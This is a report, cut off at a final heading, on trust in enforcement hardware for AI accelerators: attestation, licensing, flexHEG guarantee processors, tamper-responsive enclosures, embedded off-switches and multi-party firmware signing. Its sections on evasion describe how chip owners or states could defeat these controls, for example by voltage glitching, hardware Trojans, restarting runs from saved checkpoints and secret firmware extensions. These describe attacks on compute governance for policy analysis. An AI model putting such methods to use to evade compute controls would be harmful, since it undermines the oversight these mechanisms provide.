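# Trust in secure enforcement hardware for AI chips: open designs, firmware updates and supply chains

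## What enforcement hardware is and why rivals would distrust it

Enforcement hardware is hardware and firmware, in or around an AI chip, that verifies or restricts how the owner uses the chip. These chips are accelerators, the specialised processors (most of them Nvidia designs) that fill data centres and do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. People who want to govern AI are interested in them because they are physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs draw enough power to be visible, states can restrict who gets advanced chips, and computation comes in countable units. Building rules into the chips is the next step. If two rival states agreed to cap the size of training runs, each might use enforcement hardware to check the cap on the other's machines without reading the other's code.

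This idea gained some political urgency in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this deliberately. By late September, the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and their presidents had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they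 had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Unlike a hotline, a joint limit on training would need some means of checking compliance, and the chips are an obvious place to put it.

### What the hardware would do

Several papers classify the possible mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four: signed reports on workloads, checks or limits on how many chips work together, location checks, and licences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers more than 20 mechanisms, on and off the chip, arranged in six layers. Ansari lists 20 and rates how ready each one is, from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

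Location reporting is the closest to ordinary use. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip holds, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, even if the owner tampers with the network. However, an owner who can copy the key out of the chip can answer from anywhere. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has built optional software, starting with its Blackwell generation, that estimates a chip's location from exchanges with Nvidia's own servers.

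The technology for counting computation partly exists. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator two generations behind the newest, has counters for floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of AI training), memory traffic and power draw. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat, and says a meter fit for a treaty still needs research.

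Licences have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions of an Intel chip. Licences issued by a regulator for AI chips are still a proposal.

Refusing particular workloads is harder, because the hardware must first recognise them. Nvidia did restrict cryptocurrency mining in 2021, a precedent that Petrie (2024) mentions in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. The most comprehensive design for checking workloads, flexHEG, is also still a proposal. It would put a separate, auditable processor alongside the AI chip.

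Ansari's overall finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Treaty designers still rely on them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four, on-chip verification in four and firmware-based licensing in three. They sort every measure by whether it keeps monitored chips within the rules, keeps new chips from being diverted, or finds hidden chips. Enforcement hardware serves mainly the first purpose, and even a perfect mechanism would not cover a warehouse of older chips that lack it.

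### One chip, from power-on to a signed report

All four functions depend on the same few security features. The startup sequence of a recent Nvidia accelerator illustrates them.

Before the chip can do useful work, it must load its firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device's own processors and that the manufacturer can usually update. The owner physically possesses the memory that holds this code and might try to rewrite it, so the device first checks the firmware's digital signature. Nvidia computes this signature, a short string, from the firmware file and a secret number called its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file, and changing even one bit of the file makes the check fail. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed with an approved key. On the H100, a separate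 component performs this check, and the main processor does not start until the firmware passes.

Every other security check depends on the root of trust, a small component that nothing else checks. On the H100, it relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. If the root of trust fails, the protections built on it fail too. *BARE-AI* (2026), a design for attack monitors inside AI chips, falls back to the protection of the underlying platform once an attacker breaks the secure boot chain. One known way to break the chain is to replace the firmware, then jolt the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the false signature can pass on a device without defences against this attack.

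If last year's firmware had a security hole, secure boot alone would still accept it, because Nvidia's signature on it remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number that can only increase and rejecting any older firmware. It works only if someone raises the number after each fix. A chip whose owner never installs the fix will keep running the flawed version.

The last element is attestation, a signed statement from the device about its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the device. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia now offers to owners of its data-centre chips, sends the signed evidence to an Nvidia server, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.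 Nvidia offers this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Intel (2026) documents a similar service for the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200 that can cover several chips together, which is more advanced than the technology described in Ansari's April survey.

Customers can already use attestation, but it relies heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia designed the root of trust, holds the key that signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and, in its own attestation service, decides whether a chip passes. This is convenient for a cloud company that bought the chips from Nvidia anyway, but a pass offers little assurance to a government that suspects Nvidia, or suspects Washington of pressuring it. Even a genuine pass only identifies the firmware and doesn't show that it does what its publisher claims.

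### A chip that needs a licence

Offline licensing is the simplest complete example of enforcement built from these parts. In 2024, Petrie worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence, a small file that contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance, all signed by a regulator. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The chip checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If all four checks pass, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then runs normally while the meter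 counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The scheme is called "offline" because the owner can carry the file to the chip by any route. The regulator can stop the chip by withholding the next licence, without reaching the chip or knowing where it is. Petrie roughly estimated that, with a manufacturer's cooperation, a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The scheme's weak points include owners stockpiling licences and tampering with the meter.

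Rival states would have to trust whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key. The chip finds the regulator's public key inside the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware. Anyone with the signing key can therefore issue an update that recognises a different regulator or skips the licence check. Petrie acknowledges that a thief could steal the key or an employee could slip in a backdoor. He also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, but this would protect only the licences, not the manufacturer's key.

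A later design, in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the regulator's key into the chip's circuitry, where no firmware update can rewrite it. The key is in thousands of tiny security blocks scattered across the chip, each of which stops some essential operation unless it has a fresh licence. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. But trust in the design then depends on the circuits, which are much harder to inspect than code.

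### Three questions and two fears

Before either of two rivals could rely on a chip like this, it would want answers to three questions.

*Is the published design free of hidden functions?* Publishing a design helps, but reviewers can still miss a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, both of which were open to public scrutiny. They expect such weaknesses to be even harder to spot in physical defences, where the science is less settled.

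A flawless design does not help if the factory made something else. A hardware Trojan, meaning a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture, could bypass any monitor on the same chip, and *BARE-AI* acknowledges that this applies to its own monitor. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states. Opening and altering finished chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them, whereas a single change at the foundry affects the entire production run.

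*Who can change its firmware later?* A chip can accept new firmware after it has passed every inspection. Banning updates would not solve this problem, because someone will find a vulnerability that needs patching. Anyone who can patch the firmware can also weaken it, and the licensing example shows how easily that power can end up with a single company.

All three raise two opposite fears. The chip's user fears surveillance or a remote off switch. The other party fears a secret flaw that lets the user, or the user's allies at the factory, escape the rules while the chip still reports compliance. Petrie and Aarne set a separate design goal for each fear: no backdoors for surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that let insiders get round the rules.

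Both fears are plausible. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning over verification functions. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, since it would give a few chip-producing states leverage over everyone else. As for exemptions, Petrie and Aarne point out that the states under inspection may well help to design and make the hardware. They could, for example, steer the protective casing towards a design that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat.

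In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would use the hardware at home and inspect it abroad, so each would worry about both its own chips and the other's. Beijing could worry that American-designed chips in China report to Washington, and also that identical chips in Virginia are exempt from enforcement. Designing the hardware together would ease some of this, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the work could require deep knowledge of existing chips that neither side wants to share. Mechanisms that do not depend on the AI chip's specification might avoid some of that difficulty. Because the joint work could also be subverted, the same paper suggests developing the verification system in the open, with large bounties for finding flaws, so that an attempt is more likely to be discovered.

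### Cheating in secret and cheating openly

How strong the hardware must be depends on whether the cheater minds getting caught. A covert cheater must avoid detection. An open one need not. (O'Gara and colleagues add a milder case, the company that would spend little on an attack and dreads exposure.)

The need to avoid detection limits what a covert cheater can do. Petrie and Aarne's commercial example is Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, any of whom might have talked. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on such a project, but it would still have to get past random inspections and foreign intelligence services. Against a covert cheater, the hardware can be breakable as long as a break leaves marks, so a tamper-evident casing is enough.

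An open cheater has renounced the agreement, or is about to, and can have thousands of engineers work on the chips without hiding the damage. Marks on the casing that reveal tampering are then useless. The only defence that works is a mechanism that automatically erases keys or permanently disables the chip before the attacker gets in, and such a mechanism is far harder to build.

The kind of attack the hardware must withstand depends on its role in the agreement. If the chips only have to report violations, they don't need to detect open cheating, because everyone already knows about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on covert violations and leaves enforcement aside. If the chips must keep enforcing the rules after their owner leaves the agreement, they have to withstand the full resources of a state. Ansari would accept the lower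 standard and compares it to nuclear inspection, where an attack on the equipment should leave evidence for inspectors to find. That standard seems more realistic for any hardware that states could deploy in the next few years, but it doesn't ensure that chips will keep enforcing a treaty after their owner stops complying.

Even the lesser standard has to both work and convince the other side. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that mutual verification can fail just because states think subversion is likely enough, whether or not anyone has managed it. They would then need something more intrusive, such as letting each other see every workload in full. The last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm this, which means losing all the useful work the chips could have done.

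## The flexHEG proposal: a processor that all parties can inspect

FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") is a proposal to put a small processor of published design beside each AI chip and seal the two in one casing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency, sets out the proposal. The guarantee processor watches the AI chip and checks or enforces agreed rules. The casing, or secure enclosure, keeps the owner from interfering with either. A rival government cannot realistically review a whole accelerator, because the maker keeps the design secret and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. A processor that only watches can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its designers can publish it without giving away trade secrets.

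David Dalrymple, who came up with the concept, originally wanted a device that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself. It would have no bugs and be impossible to break into, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. By 2025 he and his co-authors had given up most of this, because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and nobody could reasonably trust a brand-new device to be flawless. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. They also made automatic enforcement optional, so a state could use the hardware only to prove what its chips had done. These concessions are sensible, but they bring back some of the surveillance that Dalrymple wanted to avoid.

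### From the data to a signed claim

Petrie and Aarne favour a design in which the guarantee processor acts as an "interlock", meaning that everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it, or at least through a buffer it can read. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to, generates a random session key, and sends it in encrypted form only to those chips. It then encrypts everything its AI chip sends out. Someone tapping the cables cannot read the data, and an undeclared chip cannot join in because it has no key.

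To enforce, say, a treaty cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run, each guarantee processor keeps a list of operation counts, one per chip. It counts its own chip's operations, attaches its list to any data it sends, and updates its list from those it receives, keeping the higher number for each chip. Separate counts prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, the counts add up to the correct total of 3,000. A single running total on A would add B's 3,000 to A's own 2,000 and show 5,000. For a million chips, the list takes up only about 30 megabytes.

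When training ends, the guarantee processor reduces the list to a short claim, for example that training took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and signs it with a private key that stays inside the enclosure. The chip's owner (the prover) passes the claim to the verifier, who checks the signature and learns only that the run was under the cap. To show that the same chips did not also carry out a larger run, the prover can present claims for every job and show that they add up to the chips' full capacity.

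An owner could cheat the cap on training operations by saving a half-trained model outside the system, then feeding it back in as "training data" for a supposedly new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for incoming data, or that the device delay its use. With a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations through ten capped runs would take about 30 months. The delay would therefore slow this kind of cheating a lot but not prevent it.

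The count also needs checking, since it may come from counters inside the untrusted AI chip. The guarantee processor could redo a random fraction of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, although they think less could work. That is a small share of the chip's computing power, but a lot for a processor that outsiders are supposed to review in full. Cryptographic proofs could in theory support some of the same claims without new hardware, but Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, call them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

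### When someone opens the enclosure

A signed claim can't be trusted if the owner can extract the key and sign anything. One common defence is a fine conducting mesh inside the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks the mesh. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in their reflections. Fans also change the reflections, which is a problem in a data centre. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes an experiment with an added surface that alters the reflections. The surface made detection more robust to fan movement and cut the bandwidth needed from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz.

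Once the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure's circuitry wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. The AI chip may still calculate, but it can no longer sign a claim that anyone would accept, which is enough for verification. If the chip must also become useless to a state that has left the treaty, the response has to destroy it. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to do this: a charged capacitor that sends a damaging voltage through critical parts, thousands of tiny one-way fuses across the chip, and nanothermite, a reactive material that burns very hot. The capacitor suits existing chips, while the fuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

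Petrie and colleagues keep this whole mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This partly addresses the fear of a hidden off switch, but only for the destructive response. A guarantee processor set up to enforce rules can still stop the AI chip from working.

The best public evidence of how well such an enclosure would hold up comes from cryptographic modules, small devices that guard keys for banks and governments. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four of these, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

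AI chips are also harder to seal. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the wall has to let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Hardware also fails often, which is a problem if technicians must never open the box. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Designers could include spare chips in a larger box, but a single break-in would then expose more chips.

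### Three ways to trust the processor

Petrie and Aarne offer three ways to reassure a government that did not make the guarantee processor, but each requires that government to trust someone or something else instead.

With *open source and scans*, the designers publish the circuits and code, and inspectors image randomly chosen finished chips and compare them with the published design. This depends on the images being detailed enough, the sampled chips resembling the rest, and reviewers having found any weakness in the design itself, because chips with a deliberate flaw in the published circuits would still match the design.

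*FPGAs* are chips whose circuits users configure after manufacture. The factory makes a fairly uniform grid, and a configuration loaded later turns it into a guarantee processor. Anyone can audit that configuration, and the regular grid may be easier to check for physical anomalies. Users can also switch between configurations that do the same job, so a hardware Trojan aimed at one particular circuit may not work. But switching does not protect against a Trojan in the circuitry that loads the configuration.

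*Voting* uses processors from several makers. They run the same instructions and compare outputs, and with three processors, the system accepts the majority output. This assumes that no two makers collude and that the processors don't share a flaw, such as one caused by a mistake in their common specification.

Aarne and Petrie describe a version for a world of two hostile blocs, in which the device contains one processor from each side and locks if their outputs differ. This prevents either bloc from faking compliance alone, but it also lets either one stop the machine by making its own processor give a different output. The design therefore reduces the fear of secret exemptions but increases the fear of sabotage. A third processor would solve this only if both blocs believed that its maker was independent. The comparison circuit also needs protection that both sides trust, perhaps two nested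 enclosures, one from each bloc.

Aarne and Petrie guess that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. They roughly estimate that buyers would accept 5% to satisfy a regulation, but would accept up to 20% only with high-level political support.

### Design, production and keys

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body to run all this. It would probably begin with an interim standard based on existing products and then work on a permanent one. They are wary of simply adopting commercial designs, because chip companies hurry to market and their customers are poor judges of security. They think open-source security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are a better starting point.

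Aarne and Petrie's advice differs by component. Experts can review a processor's logic and firmware after they are designed, and may be able to prove parts of them correct. Physical defences are hard to prove secure, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the enclosure together from scratch, with each side justifying every choice over the alternatives. A choice with a hidden purpose should then be hard to defend. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them secure. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because the builder could hide a way to restrict its rival's chips.

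The body would lock the factory's equipment to the approved design, so that making anything else required authorisation from its representative. Third-party laboratories would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to them at random. Staff from each bloc would monitor the site, and the parts would travel in tamper-evident packaging. Devices would be mixed at random before they reached customers, so that a cheater could not buy up a batch that had been tampered with.

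Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a fraction *p* of devices is sampled and a cheat adds *n* altered ones, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one in 1,000, that chance is 63% for 1,000 altered devices and under 10% for 100. The real chance of detection is lower, because an inspector must also recognise the alteration, and Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a forbidden training run, but it does little against a thief who wants to copy a finished model, which may take only one compromised device.

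A guarantee processor needs a list of the public keys that belong to genuine devices, and today Nvidia supplies that list for its own chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table of keys, so that third parties can compare them. If one government slipped in a fake device, that device's key would be missing from the other tables. The tables could still match if someone at the factory had kept a copy of a private key, so the monitors would also have to watch the step where each device gets its key.

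### Where the processor could sit

Placing the guarantee processor closer to the AI chip's circuits makes it harder to bypass, but it also takes longer to become available. Petrie and Aarne discuss several positions, and these three show the range.

| Position | Security | Auditability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main die (the AI chip itself) | Best: signals stay inside the chip, and removing the processor means altering the chip | Hard, unless the maker opens up a separate block for review | Years; needs the chipmaker and new chips |
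| Network card | Good view of traffic between servers; needs an enclosure to stop owners disconnecting it | Better: simpler than a main processor, and another company can make it | Shorter; can go into existing servers |
| Plug-in management module | Weakest: off the main data path, so false readings are easier to supply | Good, if a dedicated open module replaces the existing one | Probably shortest; operators can already swap the module |

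Faster connections also take more computing power to encrypt. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory but only 128 gigabytes a second over the link towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with 0.5% for the network link.

They consider the network card the most promising position for outside developers, and Amazon already substitutes its own cards in some Nvidia systems. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate, faster links that bypass the card. To monitor work that uses those links, the card would have to read the accelerators' memory, and a sophisticated owner may be able to fake what it reads.

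A firmware update could make new hardware unnecessary, because Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors each, some with access to everything on the chip. But the guarantee processor would then be part of a closed Nvidia product and run firmware signed by Nvidia, so a suspicious government would still have to trust the company.

### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. But they estimated that the most secure version would take much longer, with one to four years needed to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they added 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the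 day the manufacturer starts serious work. A start in December 2026 would mean a finish between summer 2030 and late 2034.

Redesigned chips were therefore unlikely to meet the target, but a firmware update or add-on hardware might have. Petrie and Aarne sketched an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million, with deployment by either route in two to four years if integration proved easy. The known funding calls were smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million for flexHEG research, according to its *Application Announcement* (2024), and Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of work in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. One early flexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail but was far from being able to control its data.

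At the end of 2026, some of the parts exist separately. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links between all 72 of its accelerators, according to VentureBeat, but Nvidia controls the encryption. In November AMD introduced a tamper-resistant line of its Versal chips, which include FPGA-style circuitry. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that a sensor layer covers the whole back of the chip, which will not start if someone damages or removes that layer. This is close to what a guarantee processor needs, although a rival state would still have to trust AMD. Software is less advanced. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that the public demonstration of this standard used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

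Nobody has yet combined such parts into a device that rival states could inspect and rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still listed memory-monitoring chiplets and accelerator enclosures as proposed solutions. Little beyond seals and cameras now looks deployable at large scale in 2027. AI coding tools may speed up development of the verification software, but they do less to shorten the time needed to manufacture chips and replace old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

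### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's proposed embedded off-switches take the opposite approach to the single, inspectable processor by spreading licence checks across thousands of blocks. A block's job can be as simple as steering data left or right. Its usage allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. To get a new allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the licensing authority, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An old licence can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

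An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Common ion-beam tools for editing chips are too coarse for the features on a modern accelerator, and each edit risks ruining the chip. Reading out the circuits would not help, because the main design stores only the public key. Petrie aims first to stop a covert, billion-dollar private project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats stopping an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

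The blocks are much harder to remove than a guarantee processor on a network card, but they are also harder for outsiders to check. Foreign reviewers of flexHEG can concentrate on one small open design and its enclosure, while reviewers of embedded off-switches need the layout of the entire accelerator to confirm that every route through it passes several blocks and that the blocks do nothing else. Petrie and Aarne warn that hardware integrated this deeply is difficult for outsiders to audit, and no chipmaker has an obvious reason to show a rival government its full layout. For a compromised factory, Petrie again proposes auditing the final design and imaging a sample of chips.

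Some of his security measures add to the auditors' work. He recommends mixing several kinds of block so that one unknown flaw cannot unlock the whole chip, but this gives auditors several designs to study. He concedes that random number generators are hard to verify, and offers a variant that uses a counter instead. Each collection of random numbers sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and the operator of an isolated facility might suspect that the transfer includes other information.

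The off-switch also does less than a guarantee processor. In its basic form, it shows only that somebody has authorised the chip to run, not what the chip is computing. Because the owner cannot remove the blocks, a state using imported chips would depend on whoever signs the licences.

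## Who may change the rules: flexHEG's scheme for firmware updates

On an ordinary chip, whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can change the rules. FlexHEG would divide that power among states, so that a guarantee processor accepts new firmware only after enough of them have signed it. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions a similar idea of updating the rules on AI chips through a secure channel under multilateral control. But nobody has built such a system. Ansari rates a related proposal, shared cryptographic control over the start of training runs, as "speculative" because it has no prototype. Ansari's open questions include what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

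### Counting signatures

Under k-of-n signing, an update is valid once at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the flexHEG report, give a short program for the check. The device starts with the new firmware file, the signatures that came with it, a stored table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number *k*. It then works through these steps:

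1. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer in its table. If the signer is not there, it skips the signature.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted one from the same signer, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It tests the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If the test succeeds, it adds the signer to a list.
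5. It repeats this for the other signatures and accepts the update as soon as the list has *k* names. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

The program only counts signatures, so the device has to check the version number and the expiry date separately.

An update can also change the table of signers and the number *k*. This is useful when a state joins the agreement or someone steals a key, but it is also risky. If four of five signatures are enough for any update, four states can approve one that deletes the fifth from the table. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a set range. A cautious state would want any change to the table to require every signer's signature.

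### Three approvers and a three-month clock

In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a basic configuration for an international agreement. The approvers are a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each guarantee processor during assembly. All of them must sign any new rules. Every update has a lifetime, after which the device locks unless it gets newer firmware. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current firmware without changing it.

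The firmware has to expire because an owner who dislikes the new rules could otherwise refuse to install them. If the devices only report and never enforce, voluntary updates are enough, because each signed report identifies the rules it refers to. The first versions might last only a month, since they are likely to have bugs. Another way to force updates is to require periodic licences that state the lowest firmware version a chip may run. Either way, the device needs a clock that its owner cannot manipulate. If it counts its own processing cycles instead of real time, the owner can leave it idle and save up running time under the old rules.

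Suppose firmware expires after three months unless any two of three approvers, A, B and C, extend it. On 1 January every device is running version 7, which expires on 31 March.

In the easy case, the three agree in February to halve the cap on training runs. They all sign version 8 and the owners install it. Each device finds three valid signatures, raises its stored version number, and refuses version 7 from then on. But the new cap doesn't bind everyone at once. If A and B install version 8 promptly and C waits until the last day of March, C alone can exceed the new cap for several weeks. A shorter lifetime would reduce this gap but create more work for every operator.

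Suppose C refuses to sign version 8. Without an extension, every device would lock on 31 March, and C could demand large concessions for its signature, especially if it had found a way to keep its own chips running. A and B can avoid this by extending version 7 to 30 June. Work then continues under the old cap while the three negotiate, and C can still veto new rules but can't shut down the industry by refusing to sign.

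A and B together can still block an extension, because C's signature alone is not enough for one. They could even sign an extension and install it only in their own data centres, leaving C's chips to lock. This would work only if C never got a copy of the signed file.

In a third case, all three sign version 8, but A and B also secretly sign an extension of version 7 and keep running that version in some of their data centres. The devices there accept the extension because it has two valid signatures, and they contain no evidence that version 8 exists. C now obeys the new cap while A and B ignore it on those machines, and A and B can repeat this every three months.

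### Who can block what

Opponents need at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a *k*-of-*n* vote, because that leaves the others with only *k* − 1 signatures. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of four, one refusal leaves four signatures and the update passes, so blocking it takes two. Under unanimity their formula gives zero, which would mean that a state with no votes could block an update.

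The same arithmetic applies to extensions, and it shows why no threshold solves both of the problems in the example:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend in secret | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so making secret extensions harder makes it easier to hold everyone's chips hostage. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this leverage, for example to force a fairer division of AI's benefits or higher safety standards. One could go further and let any approver stop all AI development, on the grounds that it affects everybody. That would be more tolerable if the veto covered only the chips used for research, so that hospitals and power grids kept the AI systems they already relied on.

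The main choice in approving new rules is between requiring unanimity and requiring a supermajority. Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But it is slow, and the approver least worried about AI effectively sets the level of caution for all. Adding approvers tends to make both problems worse. Smaller states might get a say by acting together as one approver.

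A supermajority can act faster, but it can also act against one of its members. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. States might accept this risk if they feared a concentration of power and did not know which of them would be the target. Major powers would more likely insist on having enough votes for a veto.

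Only a few states can each have a veto. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a veto takes four votes, so two states can each have one, but three cannot, since they would need twelve votes. Raising the threshold to eight means a veto takes only three votes, which makes room for three vetoes. Each additional state that insists on a veto therefore pushes the system closer to unanimity. This is a good reason to concentrate on the unanimous version, as Aarne and Petrie do.

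### Catching a double signature

C's simplest defence against a secret extension is attestation. C can ask A's and B's chips to report their firmware version, and rollback protection then stops any chip that has installed version 8 from returning to an earlier version. To cheat, A needs chips that never report. A could claim that some were lost in transit when they are in a secret data centre.

Such a claim would be hard to disprove today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

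Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device its own operating licence, which a government could withhold from missing chips. C would then want proof that A had not secretly issued those licences. Proving that something was never signed is much harder than showing that it was. Aarne and Petrie think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds a copy of the signing key.

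A more ambitious remedy is to put each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor. This processor would give every signature a serial number or time stamp, and would not sign two files with conflicting lifetimes. This would stop A from both signing version 8 and extending version 7 over the same months. If C had seen signatures 41, 42 and 44, it would know to ask about 43. (Public logs of signed firmware have a similar purpose.) However, everyone would have to believe that no copy of the key existed outside the device, and a fault in the device could hold up updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

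States could also do without common approvers. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which a state sets its own devices to follow certain rules for a fixed period and cannot undo this before the period ends. The devices can prove the commitment to a rival, which makes the same commitment in return. Each side would renew well before its commitment ran out, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning. Making one side's commitment automatically depend on the other's is difficult, so the two might take turns, committing one batch of chips at a time. Because the periods are short by design, this is a weaker promise than a permanent rule that can change only if all the approvers agree.

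### A floor that nobody can remove

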